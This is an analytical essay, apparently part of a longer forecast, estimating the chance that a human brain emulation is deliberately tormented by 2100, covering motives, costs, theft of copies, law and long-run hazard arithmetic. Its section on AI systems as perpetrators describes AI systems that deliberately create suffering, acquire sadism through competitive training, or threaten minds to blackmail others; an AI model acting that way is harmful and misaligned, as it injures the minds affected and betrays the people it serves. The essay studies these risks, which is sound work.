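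Extortion is a plausible motive because people already take hostages for ransom. Althaus and Baumann also cite research that links Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy with using threats at work. An emulation would be a convenient hostage because it needs no food or guards. If the extortionist starts hurting it to prove that he is serious, and runs it at Story's speed, the copy could suffer for decades before the family raises the money.

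### Revenge and ideology

States and organised groups have tortured people for revenge and for their beliefs. Althaus and Baumann write that Stalin gave detailed instructions for torturing his victims and ordered that their loved ones watch. Sotala and Gloor describe the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which punished members even for "impure thoughts" and kidnapped, tortured or killed people who left.

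Althaus describes Nazism, totalitarian communism and religious fundamentalism as sharing three features: complete certainty, a division of humanity into a sacred "us" and an evil "them", and a willingness to use any means. A person who holds such views can see cruelty as a duty. But mass violence doesn't require fanatics. A reader commenting on *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* cites the anti-communist killings of 1965–66 in Indonesia, which Western powers encouraged and which killed between 500,000 and 1 million people.

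Most of this history, though, is about killing people rather than keeping them alive to suffer. A regime that only wants to be rid of its enemies has no reason to emulate them. Torture to extract a confession usually ends when the torturer gets one. Revenge is the closest precedent, because the avenger may not want the suffering to end.

Until now, death has limited the revenge a ruler could take on an enemy. Hitler had a film of the executions of men who had plotted against him, but he could do nothing more to them once they were dead. If a future ruler can preserve and scan an enemy's brain, he could continue the punishment after death by emulating the enemy. There would probably be few such victims, but the ruler would have a strong motive and a government's resources.

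### Do cruel people gain power?

According to Buhler, the power of sadistic agents depends on two main factors. The first is how many exist, which depends on how widely ideas that encourage sadism spread, how people are born and raised, and how developers train powerful AI systems. The second is whether these agents can gain decisive influence, which depends on whether they see reasons to seek it, whether they know how to get it, and how well other people's safeguards work.

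Publicising the danger could therefore spread the ideas that make it worse, which is a problem for anyone trying to prevent such cruelty. Buhler takes this worry seriously because he thinks it very unlikely, by default, that any agent would sadistically cause suffering on an astronomical scale. For a single victim, however, the second factor hardly matters, because the buyer needs only one copy and enough computing power to run it, not influence over anyone else.

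Althaus and Baumann are more worried about the second factor. They suggest that people with strong dark traits might be over-represented among business, military and political leaders. Narcissistic and Machiavellian people often crave power, and ruthlessness can help them get it, especially in unstable countries where anyone unwilling to betray or kill is at a disadvantage. Their examples of such leaders include Hitler, Stalin, Mao, Saddam Hussein, Pol Pot and Ceaușescu.

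A list of dictators is weak evidence, because these men are famous for the harm they did. Althaus and Baumann acknowledge that historians may look harder for dark traits in leaders who caused disasters and overlook the same traits in others. They also accept that power can corrupt people who weren't especially cruel before, and that extremist ideologies have probably affected history much more than individual personalities have. Their best reply is that leaders with similar beliefs have behaved very differently. Khrushchev and Gorbachev broadly shared Stalin's ideology but did far less harm.

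Dark traits are plausibly more common among the powerful, but nobody knows by how much. *What is malevolence?* argues that there would be some risk even if the people controlling powerful AI were no worse than average. The same is true of emulations. The difference would matter most if only a few governments or companies could run emulations, because the character of a few leaders would then decide what happened.

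Emulated people could also be perpetrators. Althaus and Baumann recommend screening the first people to be emulated for dark traits, because they might have great influence over the society that follows. If one of them is cruel and makes a thousand copies of himself, the copies will also want to make others suffer.

### The argument from profit

Robin Hanson, who wrote *The Age of Em*, argues that torture isn't usually profitable, so most emulated experience won't be torture. He accepts that some rich people with bad intentions might pay for a lot of it, but thinks it would still be a small fraction of all emulated experience.

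This is a convincing argument that only a small fraction of emulations would be tortured. Suppose there are 10 billion emulations and 1,000 of them belong to people who torture them (invented figures). That is one in 10 million, which an economist could reasonably ignore when describing how emulations usually live. But 1,000 emulations would still have been deliberately made to suffer, which is the event this forecast is about.

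Other optimistic arguments have the same limit. Sotala and Gloor discuss one by West, who holds that people are "not evil, just lazy". In his view, they tolerate cruelty when it is the easiest way to get what they want, so better technology could remove the reason for it, as cultured meat might replace factory farming. This is a good reason to expect less incidental suffering, but it doesn't apply to a buyer who wants the suffering itself. Sotala and Gloor also describe an argument by Shulman that even a weak tendency towards kindness could lead civilisations to create more intense pleasure than intense suffering, but there could still be many victims.

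Torture could also be profitable in some cases, through extortion or by charging people to watch. Romans watched gladiators fight, and some of the fighters were convicted criminals. Sotala and Gloor think a future civilisation might again accept cruelty as entertainment. Hanson's argument would be weaker in such a society, because companies would have a reason to sell suffering.

### AI systems as perpetrators

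An obedient AI system could torment emulations because a person told it to. Althaus and Baumann imagine Hitler or Stalin with mind uploading and an AGI that does what he wants. Such a ruler might live forever, with nobody left to restrain him. The system wouldn't make such a wish any more likely, since the wish would still be his, but he would no longer need human helpers who might refuse. Roache similarly suggested that prisons can't be too unpleasant because human staff have to manage the prisoners safely, and that robot guards would remove this limit. One of her readers doubted that staff welfare limits cruelty much, given how cruel many prisons with human guards have been.

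An AI system might also want the suffering itself. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* lists AIs that deliberately create suffering as a possible cause of agential s-risks. Althaus and Baumann write that AI systems that learn by competing with each other might develop something like sadism or psychopathy, because these traits evolved in some humans, which suggests that they were sometimes useful. Sotala and Gloor suggest that a system could instead mistreat minds, or threaten to, in order to blackmail others. Its final goal might then have nothing to do with suffering.

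None of the three works estimates how likely these routes are. Most goals an AI system might have don't require human emulations. A system might run some to study human psychology, but their distress would usually be a by-product. AI perpetrators hardly change the central forecast, P(W), because cruel humans are enough to make W true. They matter much more for estimating the chance of an s-risk, because a very powerful AI system could cause suffering on a scale that no private buyer could.

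### One person in the world, or one particular operator

W needs only one person. If each of N people independently has a chance p of wanting an emulation to suffer for a long time, the chance that at least one of them does is

1 − (1 − p)^N

If the world has about 10 billion people late this century and p is one in a billion, the expected number of people with the wish is about ten, and the chance that nobody has it is less than one in 20,000. Even if p is only one in 10 billion, the chance that someone has the wish is about 63%. The historical cases and the survey suggest that p is far above one in a billion.

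The formula assumes that people's wishes are independent, which isn't quite true. A century of moral change could make everyone kinder, or nearly everyone could come to believe that emulations feel nothing. A catastrophe might leave very few people alive. Allowing for these possibilities, P(W given B and S) should be at least 95%, with a central estimate of about 99%.

The chance that a particular operator has this wish is far smaller. Nobody has measured it, but the table shows what two invented values would imply for different numbers of operators.

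| Chance that a given operator has the wish | 10 operators | 1,000 operators | 100,000 operators |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.1% | 9.5% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 1 million | 0.001% | 0.1% | 9.5% |

These are the chances that at least one operator wants an emulation to suffer, ignoring any efforts to stop them. If a few careful laboratories run every emulation, it can still be very unlikely that one is deliberately made to suffer, even if W is almost certain.

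A woman deciding whether to have her brain preserved needs a different figure, the chance that whoever ends up running her copy would want it to suffer. She should start with the small chance for a given operator, and raise it if cruel people are more likely than others to seek out copies. Someone forecasting an s-risk needs to know whether a person or system with enormous computing power has that wish. 80,000 Hours, a career-advice organisation, guesses that s-risks of all kinds are very unlikely, much less likely than human extinction. That guess is consistent with a P(W) of 99%, because a cruel person with one stolen copy is enough for W but could not cause an s-risk.

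## What separates a working emulation from one that is run to suffer?

The first human emulation will probably run in one laboratory, on very expensive hardware, with a large team watching it. Someone will almost certainly want to torment an emulation, but he is unlikely to be on that team, and if he is, his colleagues may well notice. R, the last of the four steps, requires him to get a runnable copy and use it. At first he faces four obstacles: the price of running an emulation, the difficulty of getting a copy, the lack of privacy, and the deadline, since the copy has to live through a subjective lifetime by the end of 2100.

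A dictator with his own emulation programme would face little more than the deadline. All four matter to the buyer in the opening case, because he starts with only money and a wish to make an emulation suffer.

### The price of a lifetime

In a June 2026 copy of the Metaculus question on running costs, the forecast is about $5,300 for one subjective hour of the first emulation, with a range from about $90 to $236,000. The figure of about $7,200 quoted earlier came from another copy of the same question, and neither figure is precise because there were so few forecasters. At 8,766 hours a year, a subjective year would cost about $46 million, with a range from $0.8 million to $2.1 billion.

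The table extends this to an 80-year lifetime. It also shows how many times the price would have to halve for a lifetime to cost $100 million, which a billionaire could pay, or $1 million, which millions of people could pay.

| Cost of one subjective hour | Cost of a lifetime | Halvings to reach $100 million | Halvings to reach $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| $90 | $63 million | none | 6 |
| $5,300 | $3.7 billion | 5 | 12 |
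| $236,000 | $166 billion | 11 | 17 |

Assuming the price halves every two to three years, the middle row implies that a billionaire could afford an emulation 10 to 16 years after the first one, and a millionaire after 24 to 36 years. If the first emulation arrives in 2080, the millionaire couldn't afford one until after the deadline.

An employee with access to the machine wouldn't have to pay for using it. But running an emulation for a subjective lifetime would tie up the laboratory's most valuable equipment, which is much harder to hide than an hour of abuse on a night shift.

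### Overshoot

The price of the first emulations depends on which part of the technology is developed last. Sandberg measures this with "overshoot", the number of emulations that $1 million of computing can run when the first one becomes possible. He chose $1 million because an emulation at about that price starts to compete economically with a human worker.

If hardware is the last obstacle, the first emulation runs as soon as some project can afford the computers, so one emulation costs that project's whole computing budget, D. Then

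overshoot = $1 million ÷ D

The budgets in Sandberg's model range from $1 million to $1 billion, so the overshoot is between 1 and 0.001, and no emulation is cheap in the first year.

If neuroscience is the last obstacle to emulation, computers will keep getting cheaper until the breakthrough comes. Suppose, with invented dates, that a $100 million machine is powerful enough in 2050, but neuroscientists don't work out the brain's rules until 2070. If computing prices halve every two years, the same machine costs about $98,000 by then, and $1 million buys ten emulations. Where Sandberg's results are most concentrated, that number stays below 1,000. But in the top quarter of cases it is at least several billion, and in the top tenth at least 10¹⁶. These cases come from runs in which the brain turns out to be unexpectedly simple and the breakthrough comes late. Sandberg says it is unclear how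 plausible they are.

Even an overshoot of 1,000, rather than billions, would remove the price barrier, because an emulation would then need only $1,000 of hardware.

The Metaculus price of $5,300 an hour implies almost no overshoot. Over five years of constant use, it would pay for about $230 million of hardware, which is close to what a human emulation would need at 2025 prices. The memory estimate by Zanichelli and colleagues implied 4,500 to 9,000 leading AI chips, which would cost $180 million to $360 million at an assumed $40,000 each. But few forecasters expect an emulation soon. If one arrives in 2065 and chip prices halve every four years, the same hardware would cost $180,000 to $350,000. If they halve every two years, it would cost a few hundred dollars.

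So the forecast price looks too high for an emulation created in the second half of the century. It could still be right if progress in computing nearly stops or emulation needs far more detail than the 2025 estimate allows for, and both are possible. Otherwise, high prices may protect emulations from deliberate abuse for only a few years, or not at all.

### Electricity

A human brain uses about 20 watts, or 175 kilowatt-hours a year. An emulation that used the same amount of power would cost about $18 a year to run at 10 cents a kilowatt-hour.

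Sandberg combined his model's arrival scenarios with the historical trend in computers' energy efficiency and found that most emulations need far more energy than a brain when they first arrive. In some runs, a single emulation needs more electricity than the world produces. The demand is greatest when emulations arrive early and hardware is the last obstacle. Late breakthroughs in neuroscience can produce emulations that use very little power.

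If each of the 4,500 to 9,000 present-day chips draws a kilowatt, the machine uses 4.5 to 9 megawatts, at least 225,000 times the brain's 20 watts. Its electricity would cost about $4 million to $8 million a year, or more than $300 million over a lifetime run at normal speed.

Physics doesn't rule out the 20-watt emulation. Erasing one bit of information at room temperature releases at least about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules of heat, a minimum known as the Landauer limit. At that limit, 20 watts is enough for 7 × 10²¹ erasures a second. The highest processing estimate from Zanichelli and colleagues is 3.4 × 10¹⁷ operations a second, which leaves about 20,000 erasures for each operation. But engineers may not be able to get near the limit, and Sandberg's efficiency curves start to reach or pass it after 2050, so they may be too optimistic.

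Energy use also affects privacy. A private house can't draw nine megawatts, so the first owners would need an industrial site or space in a data centre, where an electricity company and probably some staff would know that something large was running, though not necessarily what it was. If an emulation needed only 20 watts, it would use no more power than a light bulb.

### The deadline

At normal speed, an emulation takes 80 years to live through an 80-year lifetime, so one that starts after 2020 can't finish by the end of 2100. Every qualifying case therefore involves an emulation that runs faster than a person. An emulation started with 20 years left must run at four times normal speed, and one started with five years left must run at 16 times.

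Running an emulation faster leaves the total cost about the same, but the owner needs all the hardware at once. Running at 16 times normal speed would take at least 72,000 of the 2025 chips. Overshoot helps here too, because a machine that can run a hundred emulations side by side may be able to run one of them much faster, though Sandberg notes that this depends on how well engineers can split a brain's work between processors.

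### Getting a copy

Until the price of scanning a brain falls sharply, the buyer would do much better to steal a finished emulation than to make his own scan. Even the optimistic estimate for mapping a human brain's wiring was about $120 billion.

He could steal the running model instead of the raw scan, which is far too large to move easily. The model needs 1.3 to 2.6 petabytes of memory, by the 2025 estimate. That would fill 65 to 130 20-terabyte hard drives, or take 12 to 24 days to send at 10 gigabits a second. A careful laboratory should notice the missing drives or the long transfer. But storage and networks will improve, and someone may find a way to compress the model, so its size will protect it only for a while.

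Gizmodo reports Sandberg's concern that people could make bootleg copies of digital minds, and that disputes may arise over who owns a brain scan. A hospital, a cryonics company, the person's heirs and the scanning firm might all claim it. If the firm went bankrupt, its creditors might try to sell the files.

The risk of misuse depends heavily on the number of scans. The median Metaculus forecast for the busiest five years of uploading is about 177,500 people, within the range of 850 to 31 million given earlier. If each scan had a one in 100,000 chance (an invented figure) of leaking to someone who would misuse it, the chance of at least one such leak would be under 1% with 850 scans, 83% with 177,500, and practically 100% with 31 million. This calculation treats leaks as independent, but they wouldn't be, because one break-in could expose every file that a company holds and one good security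 team could protect them all.

Counting scanned people can also understate the danger. Sandberg notes that if scanning is the last technology to arrive, companies may use a few brains as templates for many emulations. Copies of ten scanned people could then work in thousands of offices, each with its own administrators and backups, and a thief would need to find only one office with poor security.

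### Defences inside the emulation

Sandberg suggests that an emulation might have built-in protection through encrypted simulation and tamper-resistant hardware. Chomanski (2022) quotes and criticises the passage in *Sims and Vulnerability*.

Encrypted simulation would let a computer run an emulation while the computer's owner saw only scrambled numbers, so he couldn't find the part of the model that produces pain and intensify it. Methods for calculating with encrypted data exist, but they slow programs enormously, and an emulation would already be among the most demanding programs to run. Even with perfect encryption, the owner could cut off everything the emulation sees and hears and leave it in solitary confinement for decades.

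Tamper-resistant hardware keeps the decryption key inside a chip that destroys the key if opened. A stolen file is useless without the chip, so this is probably the best defence against a thief who copies files over a network. It protects much less against someone who steals the whole machine, because he has the chip and can keep running the emulation in whatever surroundings he chooses.

A third possibility is to give the emulation a switch it can use to dull its pain or end its life, so that a captor could kill it but not make it suffer. But the switch is part of the software, so someone who can edit the file can remove it, and someone with a backup can restore the emulation each time it ends its life. Designers could hide the switch within the model, but a captor would have years to look for it and could test edits on one copy after another.

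All of these defences also depend on the person who makes the emulation, and a buyer who scans a frozen brain himself wouldn't install them. Built-in defences can reduce theft, perhaps by a lot, but they don't protect an emulation from an owner who is cruel from the beginning.

### Would it be illegal?

AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026) explains that AI systems are not legal persons under current US law. It isn't settled whether they count as products, services or something else. A court would probably treat an emulation as software that somebody owns. Laws against hacking and theft would then protect the owner by making it a crime to steal a copy, but the thief might break no law by tormenting the emulated mind.

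Several US states have gone further and ruled out legal personhood for AI in advance. By September 2026, according to AI Frontiers, legislators had introduced such bills in 12 states, and four had become law, in Idaho (2022), North Dakota (2023), Utah (2024) and Tennessee (2026). None was written with emulations in mind. The Idaho law also denies personhood to animals, inanimate objects and features of the environment, and its sponsors were mainly worried about environmentalism and animal rights.

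Tennessee's law almost certainly excludes emulations from legal personhood anyway. According to FastDemocracy's bill-tracking page, *HB 849* (2025), the enacted version defines "person" throughout the state's code to exclude artificial intelligence, computer algorithms, software programs, computer hardware and machines of any type. A lawyer could argue that a copied human mind isn't *artificial* intelligence, but would struggle to argue that it isn't a software program. The other three laws leave more room for argument, though Idaho's exclusion of inanimate objects might also cover emulations.

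The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469* would define AI as any software, machine or system "capable of simulating humanlike cognitive functions" and producing outputs by computation, which describes an emulation rather well. The bill would declare all such systems nonsentient "for all purposes" under state law. Owners would have to prevent harm to people and property, but would have no duties to the system. The bill probably won't pass soon. Trau (2026) reports in *Ohio likely won’t pass AI regulations before year ends* that legislators are unlikely to agree on any AI regulation before their December deadline.

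Many supporters of these bills want to stop companies from blaming their software for accidents. *Kentucky lawmaker wants to ensure AI cannot shield criminals from responsibility* (Buczek, 2026) describes a proposal with a similar aim, to stop people from escaping criminal responsibility because they used AI to commit the crime. That principle could even help an emulation, because a man who ordered an AI system to torture one couldn't blame the system. But it would help only if torturing an emulation were a crime.

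AI Frontiers expects the four laws to have little immediate effect, because AI systems have no rights to lose. Their main effect is to stop judges from recognising AI personhood later. Emulation may arrive in the 2070s, and the laws could then prevent a sympathetic judge from ruling that an emulated woman is still a person. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) points out that none of these laws has an expiry date or a procedure for reviewing the science, and none distinguishes today's AI from later systems. It proposes that such laws expire after ten years unless legislators renew them. The Nonhuman Rights Project has challenged Utah's law in court, arguing that it breaches the separation of powers, and the case was still pending in June 2026.

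These laws are less of an obstacle than they look, because the victim of a crime doesn't need to be a legal person. People go to prison for torturing dogs, which aren't legal persons. Tennessee could make it a crime to torture an emulation without changing its definition of "person". Ohio's bill would be harder to work around, since a court could hardly convict someone of cruelty to something the law declares nonsentient for all purposes.

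Some arguments against AI personhood don't apply to emulations. Hoel and Aguirre (2026), in *The Rights Monster*, argue that current artificial neural networks are unlikely to be conscious because of their architecture. An emulation has the architecture of a human brain, so someone could accept that argument and still want to protect it. Their other worry, that AI systems resemble swarms more than individuals, is a stronger objection to protecting emulations, because an owner could copy one a thousand times. *Can software suffer?* (2014), a summary of Sandberg's paper on the ethics of emulation, lists the legal status of parallel copies as an unresolved question.

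Caviola and Saad asked their experts what share of citizens would want to protect digital minds from harm ten years after the first one appears. The median answer was 50%, and it was 30% for further civil rights such as self-ownership. The experts were again assuming a machine-learning system. Support for emulations might well be higher, since an emulation could talk about its childhood and recognise its family.

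Even majority support wouldn't guarantee an effective law. Participants in the survey compared digital minds with farm animals, which many people want to protect even as they buy factory-farmed products. Cruelty for its own sake is easier to ban than factory farming, though, because no large industry depends on it. Many countries seem likely to ban tormenting emulations within a decade or two of the first emulation, but the ban will be harder to enforce than to pass.

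### Who would enforce the law?

Besides encryption and secure hardware, Sandberg proposes that emulations have strict privacy and that they either own the hardware they run on or have it legally protected, since it is in a sense their body. A right to privacy would stop an owner from reading an emulation's mind, but if computers in general had strong privacy protection, inspectors couldn't find an emulation running in someone's basement.

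Chomanski's objection is that somebody has to enforce these rules, and enforcers are no more trustworthy than the scientists they supervise. He considers several familiar arrangements:

- A licence to create emulations would keep out some obviously unfit people, but if emulations bring money or prestige, interest groups will try to control who gets one.
- Inspectors could work like child protection services. Chomanski cites studies that found no effect of mandatory reporting and investigations on children's well-being.
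- Ethics boards could review research on emulations, as they do for experiments on people. There is little solid evidence about how well such boards protect anyone.
- Voters could hold a central regulator to account, but most know little about even basic policy, and they may not care enough about emulations to learn.

He prefers competition. Emulations could earn money, pay agencies to protect them, and leave an agency that served them badly. They might also choose their citizenship, so that countries would compete for their taxes. No single guardian would then have complete power over them. People who plan to be emulated could hire an agency before the procedure, as the woman in the opening case might have done.

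This would probably work quite well for an emulation with a job, a bank account and an internet connection. The buyer's captive has none of these, so she can't earn a fee or call for help, and the agencies don't know she exists. Competition between countries can also help a cruel owner, because he can move his computers to whichever country has the least oversight.

Chomanski responds to the problem of secrecy by arguing that it would defeat any other system too, that creating emulations takes many people and resources, and that agencies would have a reason to look for hidden laboratories, perhaps by monitoring energy use. These answers are good for the first decades, but they fail once the buyer can download an emulation and run it on a small machine.

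His proposal for emulated animals suits a captive emulation better. Animals can't sign contracts, so he would let other people sue on their behalf and keep part of the damages. These bounty hunters would then search for victims who can't pay them. He recognises that plaintiffs would profit from abuse and suggests that liability insurers might limit the temptation.

Chomanski is too pessimistic about central enforcement. The studies he cites measure the effect of particular reporting rules and investigations, so they don't show what would happen if child abuse were legal. Laws against kidnapping deter kidnappers even though the police who enforce them are ordinary, imperfect people. A state could combine central and private enforcement by making cruelty a crime and rewarding whoever exposes it. Its main difficulty would be detecting the cruelty, as it would be for a private enforcer.

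### Cloning and contraband

Two precedents suggest opposite answers to whether someone will eventually get away with it.

Scientists in Scotland cloned Dolly the sheep in 1996, and many people expected cloned babies within a few years. A company linked to a religious sect claimed in 2002 to have cloned a baby but never produced evidence. Chinese researchers announced cloned monkeys in 2018. Nobody has confirmed the birth of a cloned human, although the method has been public for three decades and not every country bans it.

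Bans have not stopped illegal digital content from spreading. After courts shut down the music-sharing service Napster in 2001, people moved to other services. Sexual images of children are a more relevant case, since almost every country bans them, the penalties are severe and hardly anyone defends them. The images still circulate widely online, and victims can learn decades later that strangers are sharing them.

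| | Human cloning | Illegal digital content | The first emulations | Cheap emulations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of one more | a pregnancy, after many failures | almost nothing | hundreds of millions of dollars of hardware | low |
| Who has to cooperate | doctors, an egg donor, a surrogate mother | nobody | a large technical team | nobody |
| Can one person hide it? | not easily | yes | not easily | yes |
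| Does one leak supply everyone? | no | yes | only those with a huge computer | yes |

Demand partly explains why images of child abuse have spread and human cloning has not. Few people want a clone badly enough to accept the risks, and most who want a child have other ways to have one. The need for help also matters. One person can copy illegal content alone, so it can spread even if few people want it, whereas a would-be cloner has to persuade a doctor and a surrogate mother, either of whom can refuse or report him. Public disgust doesn't explain the difference, because people are at least as disgusted by images of child abuse as by cloning.

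Emulations would at first be like clones and later become more like files. When that happens depends largely on how much computing power they need, because a stolen emulation, unlike a stolen film, is useless to someone who has only an ordinary laptop if it needs a more powerful computer. If an emulation needs a warehouse of chips, cloning remains the better comparison even after a leak. But if it can run on a desktop computer, a single leak is enough to make files the better comparison, and no government could be confident of recovering every copy.

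The comparison with illegal content may still be too pessimistic in one respect. Police often catch people with illegal images because they trade them with others. Police could catch owners of emulations the same way, but an owner who wants only to watch one copy suffer has no reason to contact anyone after he gets it. However, he must first find a supplier, and some people who offer forbidden material are undercover police.

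### What would move P(R)

P(R) depends heavily on the delay between the first emulation and a realistic opportunity for misuse, including the months or years the copy needs to live through a lifetime. Going by the neuroscientists' answers, if the first emulation arrives by 2100, it has about a one-third chance of arriving before 2075. The middle column below assumes that this third is spread evenly over 2040 to 2075, and the other two thirds evenly over 2075 to 2100. The last column assumes a 50% chance that, given enough time, someone gets a copy and isn't stopped, which is a judgement that no data directly support.

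| Delay | Futures with enough time before the deadline | P(R given B, S and W) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 87% | 43% |
| 15 years | 60% | 30% |
| 30 years | 29% | 14% |

A defensible range is 10% to 50%, with a central estimate of about 30%. This is the least certain of the four terms because it depends on computer security and law perhaps fifty years from now.

A late breakthrough in neuroscience would raise the estimate most, because emulations would be cheap as soon as they existed and legislators would have no time to prepare. Proof that emulation needs molecular detail would lower the estimate, because the hardware would stay expensive and easy to notice for decades. That proof would also lower P(B), so the estimate and P(B) should be correlated.

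The one half in the last column could change too. Mass uploading would raise it, because more companies would hold scans and more of them would be careless. If it rose to 80%, a delay of 15 years would give 48%. A figure of 20% might be reasonable if a few laboratories kept every emulation on tamper-resistant hardware and governments controlled the sale of large computers. The same delay would then give 12%. Legal rights for emulations would help less than either of these controls if nobody could find the victims. They could even raise P(R) slightly at first, if emulations who could own property and travel between computers left backups in more places.

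## Does a long future make it almost certain?

Without the 2100 deadline, the buyer has no need to hurry. He and people like him could keep trying for thousands of years, and only one of them has to succeed. Some readers of Hanson's *The Age of Em* have concluded that success is almost inevitable, and that the victim could be a copy of anyone who uploads. Their argument goes roughly like this:

1. An uploaded mind can last indefinitely.
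2. It is software, so people can copy it and steal it.
3. Some people are sadistic, and some of those have power over others.
4. Uploading won't put an end to such power.
5. So every year there is some chance that a copy of any given mind falls into a sadist's hands.
6. Over enough years, that chance approaches 1.
7. Nothing guarantees that the captive will ever be free, and her captor can run many copies of her at once, so there is no limit to how much she could suffer.

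The first four premises are plausible if emulation works, and the fifth follows fairly naturally from them. But the sixth follows from the fifth only if the yearly chance stays high enough.

### If the hazard rate is constant

Suppose the hazard rate h is the same every year. The chance that the event happens at least once in t years is

1 − (1 − h)^t

If h is 0.1% a year, the chance is about 9.5% after 100 years, 63% after 1,000 and over 99.9% after 10,000. A smaller constant hazard only delays the rise. At 0.001% a year, the chance takes 100,000 years to reach 63%.

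Hellman makes this point in *Nuclear War* with Russian roulette. Someone who plays once a day with a 600-chambered revolver might live for several years but will eventually shoot himself. Hellman thinks that every small war and false missile alert is like another pull of the trigger, and that over a century these small risks make nuclear war "virtually inevitable" unless people remove them.

### If it falls

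Now suppose that h starts at 0.1% and declines steadily, halving every 50 years. The total chance is then about 7%, however long the future lasts. Eubanks (2008) shows why in *Survival Strategies*. If each year's risk is b times the previous year's, an infinite future carries the same risk as 1/(1 − b) years at the starting rate. Halving every 50 years makes b about 0.986, so an infinite future carries the same risk as about 73 years at 0.1%.

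*Is nuclear war inevitable?* (The Strategist, 2022) quotes a similar calculation for nuclear war by the physicist Richard Garwin. If the chance is 1% this year and falls by a fifth every year, the total chance over all time is 5%.

A falling hazard isn't always enough, though. In the middle column below, h also starts at 0.1% and halves in the first 50 years, but the next halving takes 100 years, the one after that takes 200, and so on.

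| Years | Constant hazard | Each halving takes twice as long | Halves every 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.5% | 5% | 5% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 14% | 7% |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 23% | 7% |
| 1 million | over 99.9% | 39% | 7% |

The middle column does eventually approach 100%, but extremely slowly. Rodríguez, in *Survival Models*, gives the general rule. If λ(x) is the hazard at time x, the chance that the event has happened by time t is

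1 − exp(−∫₀ᵗ λ(x) dx)

The integral is the cumulative hazard, the sum of the risk so far. The event is certain to happen eventually only if this sum grows without limit. Rodríguez points out that many events aren't certain to happen, since some people never marry and some never leave their jobs.

The argument also works only if the future is endless. If civilisation has a 0.1% chance of ending each year, it is about as likely to end before the event as after it, so the total chance of the event levels off at about 50%, even if the event's yearly chance never falls.

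### Some emulation, a given person or most emulations

The argument runs together three claims that need separate answers:

- Someone makes at least one emulation suffer for a lifetime.
- Someone does this to a copy of a given person, such as the woman in the opening case.
- Suffering of this kind makes up a large share of all emulated life.

The same assumptions can make the first claim almost certain and the other two very unlikely. To use invented figures, if there are a billion emulations and each has a one in a billion chance per year of falling into a sadist's hands, there will be one new victim a year on average, and almost certainly at least one within ten years. But a given emulation has only about a one in a million chance of becoming a victim in 1,000 years. Even if no victim ever gets free, only about one emulation in a million will be a captive after that time.

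A person's risk depends on how many copies of her exist. If each copy has a one in a million chance per year of being deliberately made to suffer, a woman with one copy faces a risk of about 0.1% over 1,000 years. If a thousand companies each run a copy of her over the same period, and the risks are independent, the chance that at least one copy is made to suffer is 63%. Someone who sells her scan as a template for office workers would therefore face a much higher risk than someone whose only copy sits in a well-guarded archive.

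A common reply to the argument is that uploaded minds may vastly outnumber sadists. This is a good answer to the claim about a given person, because a limited number of sadists can reach only a small fraction of a huge population. But a larger population makes it more likely that there will be at least one victim.

The best answer to the claim about most emulated life is that every hour of experience takes computing power, so the share of emulated experience that is torture can't be much larger than the share of computing that people spend on torture. To use invented numbers again, if sadists own a thousandth of the world's computers and use a tenth of that capacity to torment emulations, the share is about one in 10,000. More centuries raise the chance of at least one victim, but they don't by themselves raise this share. Hanson's point that torture is rarely profitable is another reason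 to expect a small share. The share could be large if a cruel ruler controlled most of the world's computers, but the passage of time alone doesn't make that certain.

Another reply is that if enough time makes capture inevitable, it should make escape or rescue inevitable too. Suppose a free emulation has a 0.1% chance of capture each year and a captive has a 2% chance of release. In the long run, she spends

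0.1 ÷ (0.1 + 2) = about 4.8%

of her time in captivity. That is a good answer to the idea that capture means suffering forever. It does much less to rule out a single lifetime of suffering. At the 10,000-fold speed that Story imagines, 80 years take about three days, and rescuers would rarely arrive in time. They might also free one copy without finding the captor's backup.

### Why the years are not independent draws

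The formula for a constant hazard assumes that the risk is the same every year, whatever happened in the years before. In 1960 the novelist and scientist C. P. Snow used this kind of reasoning to call nuclear war within a decade "a mathematical certainty". He was wrong. One failed forecast about ten years doesn't refute an argument about thousands, but The Strategist also points out that the reasoning is flawed because what people do in one year changes the odds in the next. Nuclear war was less likely in 1963 because the Cuban missile crisis had brought it so close in 1962.

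Something similar could happen with emulations. If a laboratory employee torments one for an hour and the public finds out, governments might introduce inspections before anyone torments one for a lifetime. But a leaked emulation could make misuse easier in every later year. A forecaster can still multiply the yearly chances of avoiding the event, but she has to estimate each year's chance separately, given what has happened by then.

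Her estimate might also fall because she learns more, even if the world gets no safer. Suppose she thinks the yearly hazard is equally likely to be 0.2% forever or zero forever. Her estimate for the first year is 0.1%, but it falls after several centuries without a victim, because zero then looks more likely. However long the future is, her total probability that there will ever be a victim never exceeds 50%. Ord (2023), in *The Lindy Effect*, shows more generally that when we are uncertain about a constant hazard, a long past can be evidence of a long future. *A stochastic evolutionary model generating a mixture of exponential distributions* (2015) describes how the overall hazard declines in a population when some members have one constant hazard and the rest have another.

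The total can still approach 100% under this kind of uncertainty. *A Computational Analysis of Aberrant Delay Discounting in Psychiatric Disorders* describes a result by Sozou in which averaging over possible hazards gives a survival chance of 1/(1 + kt). If k is 0.1% a year, the chance of at least one victim is 50% after 1,000 years and 91% after 10,000. A constant hazard of 0.1% a year would give 63% after 1,000 years. The averaged chance still approaches 100% because the average gives no weight to a hazard of exactly zero.

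The chance that emulations will suffer may be zero, since perhaps no computer can feel anything. A forecaster who puts P(S given B) at 70% therefore can't go above 70% for the whole event, even with an infinite future.

Five hundred years without a known victim would be only weak evidence that there had been none, unless someone had been able to look. A captive emulation on a private computer might go unnoticed, whereas a nuclear war would be obvious.

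### What could make the hazard fall

If humans stopped ageing, they too would face some risk of kidnapping and torture every year, but few people would conclude that everyone was almost certain to be tortured eventually. In some periods of history, an ordinary person had a substantial chance of being enslaved, and much of the world has since greatly reduced that risk. Emulated societies might develop equally good protections, although a thief could copy an emulation's file and leave the original in place, which a kidnapper can't do with a human.

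Good security would help most if it came early. *Survivorship curves and existential risk* explains that cutting the hazard early raises the chance of reaching a distant date safely more than an equal cut made later. With a hazard of 0.1% a year, halving it at once reduces the chance of the event within 1,000 years from 63% to 39%. If people wait 500 years to halve it, the chance is still 53%.

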